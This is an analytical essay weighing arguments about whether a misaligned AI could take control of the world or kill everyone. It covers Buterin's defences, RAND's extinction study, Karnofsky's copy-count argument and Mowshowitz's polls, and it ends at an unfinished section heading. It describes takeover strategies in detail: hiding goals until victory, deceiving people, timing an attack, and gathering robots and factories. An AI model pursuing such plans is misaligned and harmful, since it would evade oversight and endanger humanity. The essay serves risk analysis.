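Buterin thought that with enough monitoring, a disease could hardly spread worldwide unnoticed. He pointed out that the usual laboratory method, PCR, can't find a new virus because it works by copying known genetic sequences. The alternative, metagenomic sequencing, reads the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target first. The Center for Health Security (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, says that this could reveal even new or engineered organisms. It has been slower and more expensive than PCR, but its cost has fallen.

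Sewage is convenient to sample because one sample can cover a whole town and doesn't depend on anyone visiting a doctor. Brown Pandemic Center's *Wastewater Surveillance for Infectious Diseases* (2026) reports that sewage monitoring in Texas picked up signs of bird flu weeks before clinical outbreaks. Lungfish (2025), an American sequencing project, reports that it found measles in wastewater from two states before health authorities had heard of any cases there. Both are early warnings, but of diseases that people already knew to look for.

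Monitoring for known diseases is now common. The Brown Pandemic Center counts more than 3,000 wastewater sites in 58 countries that use PCR, sequencing and other methods. Untargeted sequencing is much rarer. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, an American network whose first large release contains 1,206 samples taken from 27 sites over two years. By the network's own account, most of the metagenomic wastewater data in the main public archive comes from CASPER, so few others can be doing this on a large scale. SecureBio, a CASPER partner that would like the network to grow, says in *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* that the world still lacks sensitive, real-time monitoring for many known and unknown pathogens, and these figures are consistent with that.

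The method is also expensive because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6 percent of the sequences could be assigned to viruses, even after the researchers had tried to concentrate the viruses. Most viruses detected in sewage infect bacteria or plants. Laboratories therefore have to sequence a very large amount of material to find the little that concerns human health, so cheaper sequencing directly lowers the cost.

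Sewage monitoring supports Buterin's claim about alarms better than it supports his factor of 3. That factor came from infected people learning their status immediately and staying at home, which requires testing each person. A city can detect an outbreak from samples taken at a treatment works, but it can't use them to identify who is infected.

Buterin expected much more than this to be available in 2030. If the scenario's technology exists, he wrote, people could have microscopic filters inside their noses and lungs, or a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment as soon as it detects an infection. He conceded that his biological arguments don't cover some parts of the scenario, such as killer drones the size of mosquitoes. But he thought these couldn't produce the sudden, clean victory that *AI 2027* describes, and that it was easier to see how people could defend against them.

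### Three preconditions

Filters and sensors are useful only if someone installs them and keeps them working while an AI is trying to stop that. Buterin therefore listed three conditions that have to hold if his defences are to protect more than a small community of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, including its defences against disease and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1 (the AI that controls the world by the end of the race ending).
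2. Consensus-1 can't hack the defences of every other country, city or security zone and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

He thought the first condition might or might not be met. Some police forces are centralised and others are local, and advanced AI would force countries to rebuild their security anyway. Governments might all come to depend on one supplier, or they might choose systems that communities develop locally and anyone can inspect. He thought pessimists gave up on the other two conditions too easily, and he spent the rest of his argument defending them. His sections on hacking and persuasion are mainly about keeping the other defences working.

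The conditions are easier to meet than they look because they don't have to hold everywhere. The second condition fails only if the AI can disable every zone's defences at once. If a few countries kept theirs, the AI would not get the quick and total victory in the story. Buterin thought that even a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Kokotajlo accepted that these conditions would be enough to stop a single strike from wiping everyone out, but not enough for humans to go on to win. To win, he wrote, France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies, as well as protect its power grid from superintelligent hacking. But he admitted that his team had been under pressure to keep the story simple, and that he expected real events to be messier than a single strike. So the two men mostly agree about what the defences would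 achieve in the first days of a war, though they disagree more about how it would end.

### Hacking

Buterin thinks computer security strongly favours defenders in the long run, though he admits that most of the very smart people in the field would be less optimistic. He describes a common view, among security professionals as well as the public, that computer security is a lost cause and that defenders can only fix flaws as they turn up and keep a stock of their own attacks as a deterrent.

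Attackers usually break into computer systems through bugs, which are mistakes in the code. If only attackers had an AI that could find bugs far better than people can, they would find a great many, and Buterin accepts that this could happen in the short term. But if everyone can use such AIs, developers can automatically search each new version of a program before they release it, and the bugs that the AI can find will be gone by the time an attacker sees the program.

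This relies heavily on both sides having similar tools. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and the developer's AI finds 95 percent of them, leaving 50. An attacker with the same AI finds none of those 50. An attacker with a better AI, which finds 99 percent of the bugs, including all those the developer's AI found, finds 40 of the remaining 50, and one might be enough. The attacker's advantage comes from the gap between the two AIs, so making both of them better doesn't necessarily remove it.

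Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, could change this. A proof covers every possible input, so a cleverer attacker can't find an exception to it. Such proofs have traditionally taken so much expert labour that people have reserved them for small pieces of critical software, and cheap AI labour would remove much of that obstacle. Buterin also expects developers to use sandboxing more, which confines a program so that a mistake in one part can't spread, and to reduce the amount of code that a system's security depends on.

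Buterin doesn't expect bugs to disappear. He thinks some will survive because human intentions are complicated, and a program can match its description exactly without doing quite what people wanted. Others will survive in software where security matters little, because companies will prefer to use better tools to write more code. He argues that neither reason applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive", because people know they want the attacker kept out and would have every reason to pay for that protection.

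He is probably right about the second kind, but the first is harder to dismiss. "Keep attackers out" is a clear goal, but a description of it that a computer can check has to specify what the machine is and everything an attacker could do to it. Kocher's timing attack worked because the ciphers' designers had left the physical machine out of that description. Buterin answers that hardware standards have to rise as well. He points to IRIS, an existing effort to make hardware easier to verify, and expects manufacturers eventually to design the production of critical parts around the checks people will run on them. That would let the proof cover more of the physical machine, but someone would still have to decide what to include.

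His evidence for the trend was thin. He took a graph of bugs per thousand lines of code, which assumed the best security practices, from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. He relied more on a challenge to the scenario's assumptions. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't produce code without such flaws, he wrote, we should doubt that superintelligence is anywhere near as powerful as *AI 2027* depicts.

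This is a good argument that secure systems are possible in the scenario. It doesn't show that the defenders would have them, because the 100 million copies work for the attacker. It also barely applies to the years before anyone has replaced the old software, which Buterin himself worries about in the short term.

### Persuasion

Technical defences would be no use if the AI talked people out of having them. Buterin warns of an AI that could convince enough people that they need no protection from it, and that anyone who tries to build some is a criminal.

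Buterin's first remedy is a more varied information system. If most people get their news and arguments from a few large platforms, an AI that influences those platforms reaches most people. He thinks the internet has been breaking up into smaller communities since Twitter lost its central place, and he welcomes this, though the process is chaotic. Variety alone may not help much against an AI that can write a different argument for every community, but the AI would have to succeed in many communities instead of on a few platforms.

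The second is a personal AI that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to that user. It would point out manipulation, check claims and warn of threats. Buterin's example of an early version is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He sees fraud protection as a natural market for testing such tools. The personal AI wouldn't need to be as capable as the persuader, because a person with a slightly weaker AI on their side is in a much better position than a person alone. This is somewhat plausible, since spotting a trick can be easier than inventing one, but an app that recognises scams is far less capable than an adviser that could detect a superintelligence's manipulation.

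Buterin recognised that the whole population was unlikely to adopt such tools in the time the scenario allows. But he argued that if everything important happens within one election cycle, equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions may be enough. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo objected that nobody in the race ending works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly believes it has. Building a loyal personal AI would therefore require solving the problem OpenBrain failed to solve, at least for an AI strong enough to be useful. Lifland thought it might matter more whether people in 2028 could evaluate an AI's loyalty than whether they could build a loyal one. If evaluating loyalty were possible, the misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering how, which might be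 a serious constraint on AIs only somewhat better than humans.

Yudkowsky hadn't yet read Buterin's post when he commented, but he asked anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead about the people who had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. He wanted to know where he could find an AI to talk them out of it, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic. His examples count against Buterin's expectation that people will install defensive technology in time once it exists, though they don't show that defensive tools fail when people build them. The small number of care homes with air filters is also evidence against that expectation.

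### "Armor the sheep"

Buterin drew several policy conclusions from all this. He still wanted to slow superintelligence down, since each extra year gives people more time to prepare, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. Buterin noted that some of the hardware he wanted for security would also help countries verify a treaty on advanced chips. He insisted that such a treaty must not exempt military projects, because he considers people close to the military the main source of risk. His other conclusions were that:

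- work on making AIs behave well is still worthwhile, unless it turns into work on making them more capable;
- rules that make AI companies more transparent are still worthwhile too;
- opposing open AI models (ones that anyone can download and run) becomes more dangerous, because defence fails in exactly those worlds where one developer gets far ahead of everyone else;
- racing to beat China becomes more dangerous for the same reason; and
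- publicly funded AI becomes more attractive, because it would put new abilities in the hands of the people who run essential services.

He did not conclude that people should speed up development of the most advanced AI as long as they publish it. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and about the danger of assuming that the only way forward is one dominant, well-behaved AI.

They disagreed over what kind of defence to build. Buterin wanted to do more to "armor the sheep", by making people, buildings and computers harder for any attacker to harm, and less to "hunt down all the wolves", by finding and stopping every possible attacker. Some people think stopping every attacker would require a single power to watch the whole world. One of Buterin's reasons was that a country trying to create such a power would alarm the others. The other was that a powerful AI that took over a central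 system of surveillance and force could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect, whereas defences such as air filters would be much harder to use against them.

Kokotajlo said this might be the only item on the list he disagreed with. He would also choose armour if he could, but he thought it isn't feasible for some threats. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't have everyone wear body armour all day. He wanted to decide case by case, and he put superintelligence among the threats that armour can't handle. He wrote that some weaker AIs might safely be misaligned, but that the most powerful ones must not be.

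The comparison with murder helps Kokotajlo only up to a point. Police can catch murderers because the state is far stronger than any murderer, but nobody would be far stronger than a misaligned superintelligence. His own remedy is therefore to make sure the strongest AIs are never misaligned, through international agreement on how to develop them. Defences against known attacks would then be a precaution against smaller dangers, but if that remedy fails, they are the only one of the two kinds of defence that could still be working.

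## The case that killing everyone is hard by any known means

Most of Buterin's defences don't exist yet, or exist in very few places. But people already have some protection in their numbers and spread, since there are more than eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere on land. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could overcome that protection. RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published the report in May 2025.

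Vermeer was sceptical at first, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war had seemed more real to him than AI doom. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside those two dangers. Forecasters often gave AI a 0 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but Vermeer doubted that such forecasts helped anyone make policy. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* had similarly complained that warnings with no specific pathway to extinction alarm people without giving them anything they can do. So the RAND team tried to work out in detail how an AI could cause human extinction.

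### What the team set out to test

They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. To test this, they asked how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that many people already regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try.

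The hypothesis is about what people can describe, so one convincing scenario would refute it and show that AI might be a real danger. If nobody could think of one, the hypothesis would hold, but the study still couldn't rule out danger, because a superintelligence might be able to kill everyone easily by an unknown method.

The team also counted only the death of the entire species. Vermeer explained that they wanted to take the risk of extinction seriously, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough. Others at RAND use broader definitions. At a RAND panel covered by The Debrief, Boudreaux said that AI would also be an existential risk if it left people alive but no longer doing anything meaningful or connected to each other. The strict definition makes the question clearer, but a reassuring answer could still allow for billions of deaths.

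### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight) would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This last argument is the weakest, since less ash might still be enough to kill everyone.

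Ladish had reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, when the world had about 14,000 warheads. He put the chance that a full-scale war would cause extinction below 1 percent, but thought the chance might rise if countries deployed many more warheads or changed their designs. The world had 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War. Geist, another speaker on the RAND panel, said that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to. The finding therefore applies to the weapons that exist now, and an AI that controlled a country's factories would not be limited to them.

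The team's other reason for reassurance was that an AI couldn't get the weapons fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report says that strict safeguards in the command systems rule this out "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access. This protection is much less durable than the number of warheads, because a government could remove it by changing its procedures.

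A commission of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* is more worried. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission assessed 17 threats and judged that only two, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, have "extinction potential" this century. The commission argued that famine after a nuclear war would reach every region, even those far from the fighting, as food systems failed one after another. The disagreement with RAND may be smaller than it looks, because the journal's editorial on the commission's analysis called the likelihood of both dangers low, and Vermeer wrote only that a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction. But famine is a useful test of his argument, since people who live far from every target can still depend on food from elsewhere.

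### Disease and the arithmetic of survivors

Vermeer thought that a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of everyone would leave far more than that. The table shows how many people would survive at different death rates, in a world of 8.2 billion:

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
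| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |
| 99.99999 percent | 820 |

To get down to about 4,000 people, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every two million. This is why extinction is so much harder than catastrophe. Most of the difficulty lies in the rows below the first, even though the first row accounts for most of the deaths.

The share of humanity killed also depends on two different things, which are how many people the disease reaches and how many of those it kills. If it reaches a share *c* of a population *N* and kills a share *f* of the people it reaches, then:

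survivors = *N* × (1 − *c* × *f*)

The RAND team judged that an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, which would make *f* almost 1. Almost all the survivors would then be people it never reached. If one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 820,000 people would survive, however deadly the disease was. Vermeer therefore saw isolated communities as the main obstacle, because people would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

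This is another reason to want the monitoring Buterin proposed. A warning that fails to stop an outbreak can still prevent extinction, as long as some communities hear it in time to close themselves off and can feed themselves while they wait.

Whether survivors could rebuild depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. Eight thousand people living together might rebuild, but the same number scattered across the world in groups of ten might not. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, describes the requirement for extinction as eliminating virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and leaving the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An attacker could therefore succeed without finding every survivor. The RAND team made a related point, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A population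 reduced that far would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the attack to rebuild.

The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

### Deliberate heating of the climate

The third case counted most against the hypothesis. The team didn't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

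Living far apart protects people from attacks that have to reach them one community at a time, but not from a change to the whole planet, because even an isolated village shares the same atmosphere. The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that such a change was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The team had found a way for everyone to die, but they hesitated to call it a complete falsification because they were unsure what AI would contribute. The physics would be the same whether people or an AI made the gases. An AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide its purpose, its actions and their effects from everyone who monitors the air. The comparison with plastic shows that modern industry could produce the quantity needed, but plastic is one of the world's largest industries, and an operation that size would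 be difficult to conceal. The team had no convincing account of how an AI could carry this out.

### Four things the AI would need

From the three cases, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. It would need causing extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
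4. It would need to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer wrote that an AI without all four would fail. The first requirement, the objective, reflects the team's view that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But killing everyone wouldn't have to be the AI's final goal. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* kills people only because they are in the way of its expansion. The Lancet commission also worried that an AI might adopt subgoals that led it to seek the elimination of humanity. And an AI that covered the Earth with its own industry could leave people nowhere to live without aiming to kill them, though it would need vastly more power than the AIs in the RAND cases.

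The second and third requirements can partly substitute for each other, since an AI with more human helpers needs fewer machines. An AI that was very good at persuasion would also find it easier to get control of factories. So it would be a mistake to treat the four requirements as independent and multiply the odds of meeting each.

The fourth requirement is the strongest protection today. AI now depends on power stations and data centres that need people to run them, and the report says this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that attacked too early would therefore destroy itself before it could deal with the survivors. But that risk only gives it a reason to wait until robots can do the work.

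Four months after the extinction report, Vermeer himself warned about those robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) wrote that a single software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. They considered it plausible that someone could soon build a robot capable of general work, controlled by an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though they noted that experts disagree about when such AI will arrive. The attacks they described would cripple a country's infrastructure, which is well short of extinction. They also warned that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore essential services. That change would also make people more dependent on machines and an AI less dependent on people. They advised governments to begin regulating before the robots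 arrive.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI has met all four requirements by 2030. It sees people as an obstacle, runs an economy full of robots, has the trust of both governments, and no longer needs anyone to maintain it. It also has drones ready to kill anyone who survives the disease, the follow-up that the RAND team thought necessary. The RAND report is therefore consistent with the scenario's account of the deaths. It shows how much the AI would have to gain before it could kill everyone, which takes more than two years in the scenario. Some critics conclude that gaining control is the real danger and that the method of killing hardly matters.

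### Where the report is less reassuring than the article

Vermeer's article in Scientific American has a calmer tone than the report. Its subtitle promises that a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy", and Vermeer never mentions there that the team regarded the climate case as a potential falsification of their hypothesis. (On disease he was blunter than the report, and called pandemics a plausible extinction threat.)

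He also assessed each danger separately in the article, while the report says a capable attacker might realistically combine several. A disease would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if a second attack then hit the places where survivors lived. If two methods each killed 99.99 percent of people and their effects were independent, only about 82 of 8.2 billion people would survive both. In reality the effects would overlap, because a community that is hard to reach by one method is often hard to reach by others. But an attacker could choose the second method to target the survivors of the first, so the number who would survive any single attack is a poor guide to how many would survive a series of them.

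The report also says that various human groups could plausibly carry out an attack with a new disease in the future, and the Los Angeles Times points out that humans are in charge of the attack in the report's disease scenario. Such a group would supply the objective and some of the physical control, so it could use an AI that fell well short of the four requirements. That is a different danger from a misaligned superintelligence, but it could arrive sooner.

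### Why only three fields?

Soon after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a critique objecting that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. People had picked those three fields, and the Observatory thought the team was trying to predict the choices of something vastly smarter than themselves. Demski made much the same objection to Buterin the following month.

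One rejoinder is that even a rogue superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, so a critic should start by naming a strategy the team missed. This is a fair demand if the critic disputes the team's hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive scenario, since describing one would refute it. It is much less fair if the critic only wants to show that the study doesn't prove we are safe. That critic can point out that the team considered only three strategies and never argued that the list was complete.

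Critics had already named a fourth field, nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario used microscopic machines, and Vermeer mentions nanotechnology in his article as something the most pessimistic people expect. The team didn't make it one of their cases. Their approach relied on quantities such as the number of warheads or the mass of a gas, and nobody has comparable figures for a technology that hasn't been built. A method like theirs will always be better at judging dangers that people already understand.

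Some people who fear extinction admit that they find it hard to give details of how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the paper that the arguments for these dangers are unsound and called them science fiction. But the lack of a published scenario is weak evidence for his view, because anyone who thought of a workable plan for killing everyone would have a good reason not to publish it.

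The study solidly supports Buterin's claim that none of the familiar routes to killing everyone is close to certain to succeed, but it also shows that some are physically possible. Yudkowsky's comparison with a drive to the airport assumed that a route existed, and the climate case is evidence that at least one route to extinction does, even if an AI might never be able to take it. This also helps the lower-bound argument somewhat, since its floor is no longer obviously zero, but the team gave no probability that would show how high the floor is. The team's starting hypothesis, which would have been the most reassuring result, did not clearly survive their analysis.

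The team barely examined unknown methods. The four requirements might apply to some of them, but the team derived those requirements from three known cases, and whether they apply to unknown methods is part of the larger dispute about what we can learn from known ones.

Vermeer's policy advice has the same gap. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain. Someone could accept all his findings and still disagree, since they don't determine how much risk is worth taking. He proposes reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving monitoring for pandemics, each of which would make one of the three known routes harder. He also recommends research on AI safety, even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. This is the only one of his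 four proposals aimed at the AI itself, so it is the most likely to help against a method nobody has thought of.

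## The case that control comes first and the method hardly matters

RAND's cases start with people still running the world, so the AI has to cope with governments, monitoring and isolated communities while trying to kill everyone. But an AI could take control first, by earning money, hiring people and doing more and more of the economy's work. After that it could kill people slowly, by whatever means were convenient, or leave them alive. People who expect things to go this way think the takeover is the dangerous step and might not require any invention.

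### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, without defending it there, that people keep building AIs that plan and do research as well as humans, and that these AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether they could defeat us, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

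The usual argument, which Karnofsky draws from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and invent weapons that no army could resist. He takes this seriously but doesn't rely on it. He considers AIs that are about as capable as people, each able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. In his argument, the danger comes from how many there are.

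Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

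The same computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. This number depends entirely on the ratio between the two assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million, which is still a very large workforce. Karnofsky says the report's central estimates would give him more copies, but at a later date than the 2036 he assumed.

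He expects the number to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about those people even though they had no bodies here.

A large workforce doesn't guarantee power. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that anyone could organise hundreds of millions of new AI workers in a year, or that they would be useful outside fields that need a lot of thinking. The critic still found a takeover plausible and didn't think it required that many copies.

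Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop an AI rebellion. He expects that by the time anyone wanted to do so, AIs would be doing much of the world's work and would mostly have behaved well, as people planning a revolution do until they see a real chance of winning. Some humans would also side with the AIs, for money or out of fear, and could give them a base that the authorities couldn't easily identify or attack. He calls the details speculative. He also argues that limiting the number of human-level AIs wouldn't remove the danger, because an escaped AI could copy itself onto the many other computers in the world.

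His premise that the AIs cooperate matters more than the number of copies. If half of the 300 million were loyal to people, his comparison with a hostile planet would no longer fit, and he concedes that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. It doesn't help if the AIs side with each other. (Whether rival AIs would do so is a separate dispute.)

Karnofsky's argument gives a lower bound on an AI's ability to gain control, whereas Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario gave one on its ability to kill. Yudkowsky's scenario depended on molecular machinery that nobody has built, but Karnofsky's argument depends on skilled work that people already do, so a critic can't dismiss it as bad physics.

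### A plan with nothing new in it

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, ran a series of Twitter polls about a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet. It was smarter and much faster than people and could copy itself. But he stipulated that it couldn't make itself smarter, invent fundamentally new technology or control minds, and that its plan had to be simple enough for anyone to understand.

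In his polls, Mowshowitz divided an AI's plan to kill everyone into ten steps and asked his readers whether each would work if the earlier ones had. The AI makes money and pays people to do things for it. It prevents anyone from creating another superintelligence, and it gathers power until the people who work for it are in charge. It then automates the infrastructure and kills everyone.

Mowshowitz thought the AI would obviously win, but only 34.1 percent of his followers who voted thought the whole plan was more likely than not to succeed, while 49.1 percent thought it wasn't. They most doubted that the AI could prevent rival superintelligences, which 48.6 percent expected to fail and 43.7 percent expected to work. Mowshowitz agreed that this step matters most, because an AI with rivals would have to fight its equals, while an AI without them can take as long as it likes. He was more surprised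 that about a third of voters doubted the final step, in which the AI already controls the world and no longer needs anyone. He acknowledged that his followers aren't typical of the public, but the answers show that some people reject the idea of such a capable AI no matter what advantages it starts with.

Some skeptics find it odd that no person has taken over the world if money and hired help are enough to do it. Mowshowitz answered that people have one body and a short life, struggle to find accomplices they can trust, and fear retaliation. An AI that could copy itself would have fewer of these problems. But he also admitted he was puzzled that people don't exploit society's weaknesses far more often. One reader, equally puzzled, replied that a model of the world that can't explain this is missing something important. The reader has a point, because whatever has protected society from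 ambitious people might also slow down an AI.

### The surrender of the Netherlands

The Existential Risk Observatory's critique of the RAND report argued that taking control is far easier than killing everyone, and that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, whereas extinction would require killing almost everyone.

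The ratio understates what it took to make the Dutch surrender. The bombing of Rotterdam came on the fifth day of an invasion in which many soldiers had already died, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch gave in to an army that was already in their country, and their government carried on the war from London. An AI would need some comparable force, or control of someone else's, before a single attack could make a country surrender.

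People also surrender because they expect to be better off than if they kept fighting. Germany wanted Dutch farms, factories and offices to stay open, and an AI would want something similar while it still needed people to run its power stations. The comparison works fairly well for that period, but badly once the AI has robots and no use for subjects. If people knew such an AI meant to kill them, they would gain nothing by surrendering, so it would have to hide its intentions or be strong enough to win anyway.

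The occupation supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. The occupiers deported and murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, more than 100,000 people, and Dutch officials and population registers made it easier to find them. Control made killing possible on a scale that the invasion had not. But the Nazis already wanted to kill Jews, and an AI in control would also need some reason to kill.

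A reader objected that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The Observatory replied that control makes extinction easier, because whoever has it can order some people to kill others, and that an AI would then have billions of years to act. The two positions are compatible, because RAND's four requirements are what an AI must have when it kills everyone, and the Observatory was describing how it might get them.

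### Outlasting the people who keep it running

As the RAND report points out, an AI that killed everyone too early would destroy itself. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in more detail. It was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that if this happened in something like today's world, both sides would lose. The group estimated that a GPU, the kind of chip that most advanced AI runs on, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

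Even if a superintelligence worked all this out for itself, AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of its skills until it had tested them, and that people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own electricity grid much sooner than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or force the right engineers to help, but they are spread across many companies and countries. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore the problem, but AI Impacts thinks such an AI would probably lack long-term goals and so have less reason to seize power.

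Most replies to the LessWrong copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), accept that today's AI couldn't survive alone but deny that a superintelligence would make the obvious mistake of killing the people it depends on. One reader pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence first. Another suggested that it might find simpler ways to make computers, or keep some people alive for several generations to do the work. A third worried more about a weaker AI that seizes computers and power supplies without thinking ahead, causes a catastrophe, and then finds that nobody is left to repair it. Depending on humans would not stop such an AI from killing them.

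Readers also disagreed about how long an AI could last on what people left behind. One cited reports of GPUs lasting for decades, and thought a careful AI could salvage hundreds of millions of them while it learned to make more. If it ran a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest well, a stock with a six-year working life would last about 60 years. A sceptic imagined being such an AI, with 10,000 robots and no living people, and thought it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new GPUs. The AI would only need to make some kind of working chip before the old ones ran out, not match today's industry, but each machine it built from scrap might be cruder than the last.

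One LessWrong writer tried to describe an AI takeover in a world where nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. The AI gains control of one country through human politicians, builds an economy of robots there, and attacks the rest of the world only when the robots can run everything. The writer considered the robots essential because without them an AI could only rule over living people, or kill everyone and then fail.

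People disagree about when that will become possible. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discussed what they call self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thinks it is nearly imminent. Lee, the journalist who doubts that AI could cause extinction, thinks it might never happen. If he is right, an AI in control would have to keep many people alive for as long as it wanted to exist.

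### When to act

A misaligned AI that cared about the future would have to weigh the danger of acting too early against the danger of waiting. In the robot story, the AI would be most exposed while it was building its robots, because other countries with nuclear weapons might attack once they understood what was happening, so it would have to hide them. Another reader doubted that it would need to, since companies would gladly buy robots that did useful work, and the robot economy could outgrow the human one. People might then be pushed off their land much as English villagers lost the commons to enclosure, without much that looked like a war.

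A slow takeover of this kind gives people no obvious moment to resist. The defences Buterin proposed, such as air filters and secure software, would also do little to prevent it, because they don't stop people from selling factories. His demand that many different people control the world's security is more relevant, because it would limit what a robot economy could buy.

Waiting is risky for the AI, because its makers might discover its goals and retrain it, or someone might build a rival. The less secure its position, the stronger its reason to act before it is ready, but a hurried attack might leave many survivors or fail completely. In the meantime, people are useful to it as workers and allies. Killing many of them would turn the rest against it while it still needed their help.

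Once it had robots and no rivals, these reasons for patience would disappear. So would most of the reasons for attacking, because people could no longer endanger it. Whether it then killed them would depend on what it wanted and on how many resources it would take to keep them alive.

### Reasons to kill people who have already lost

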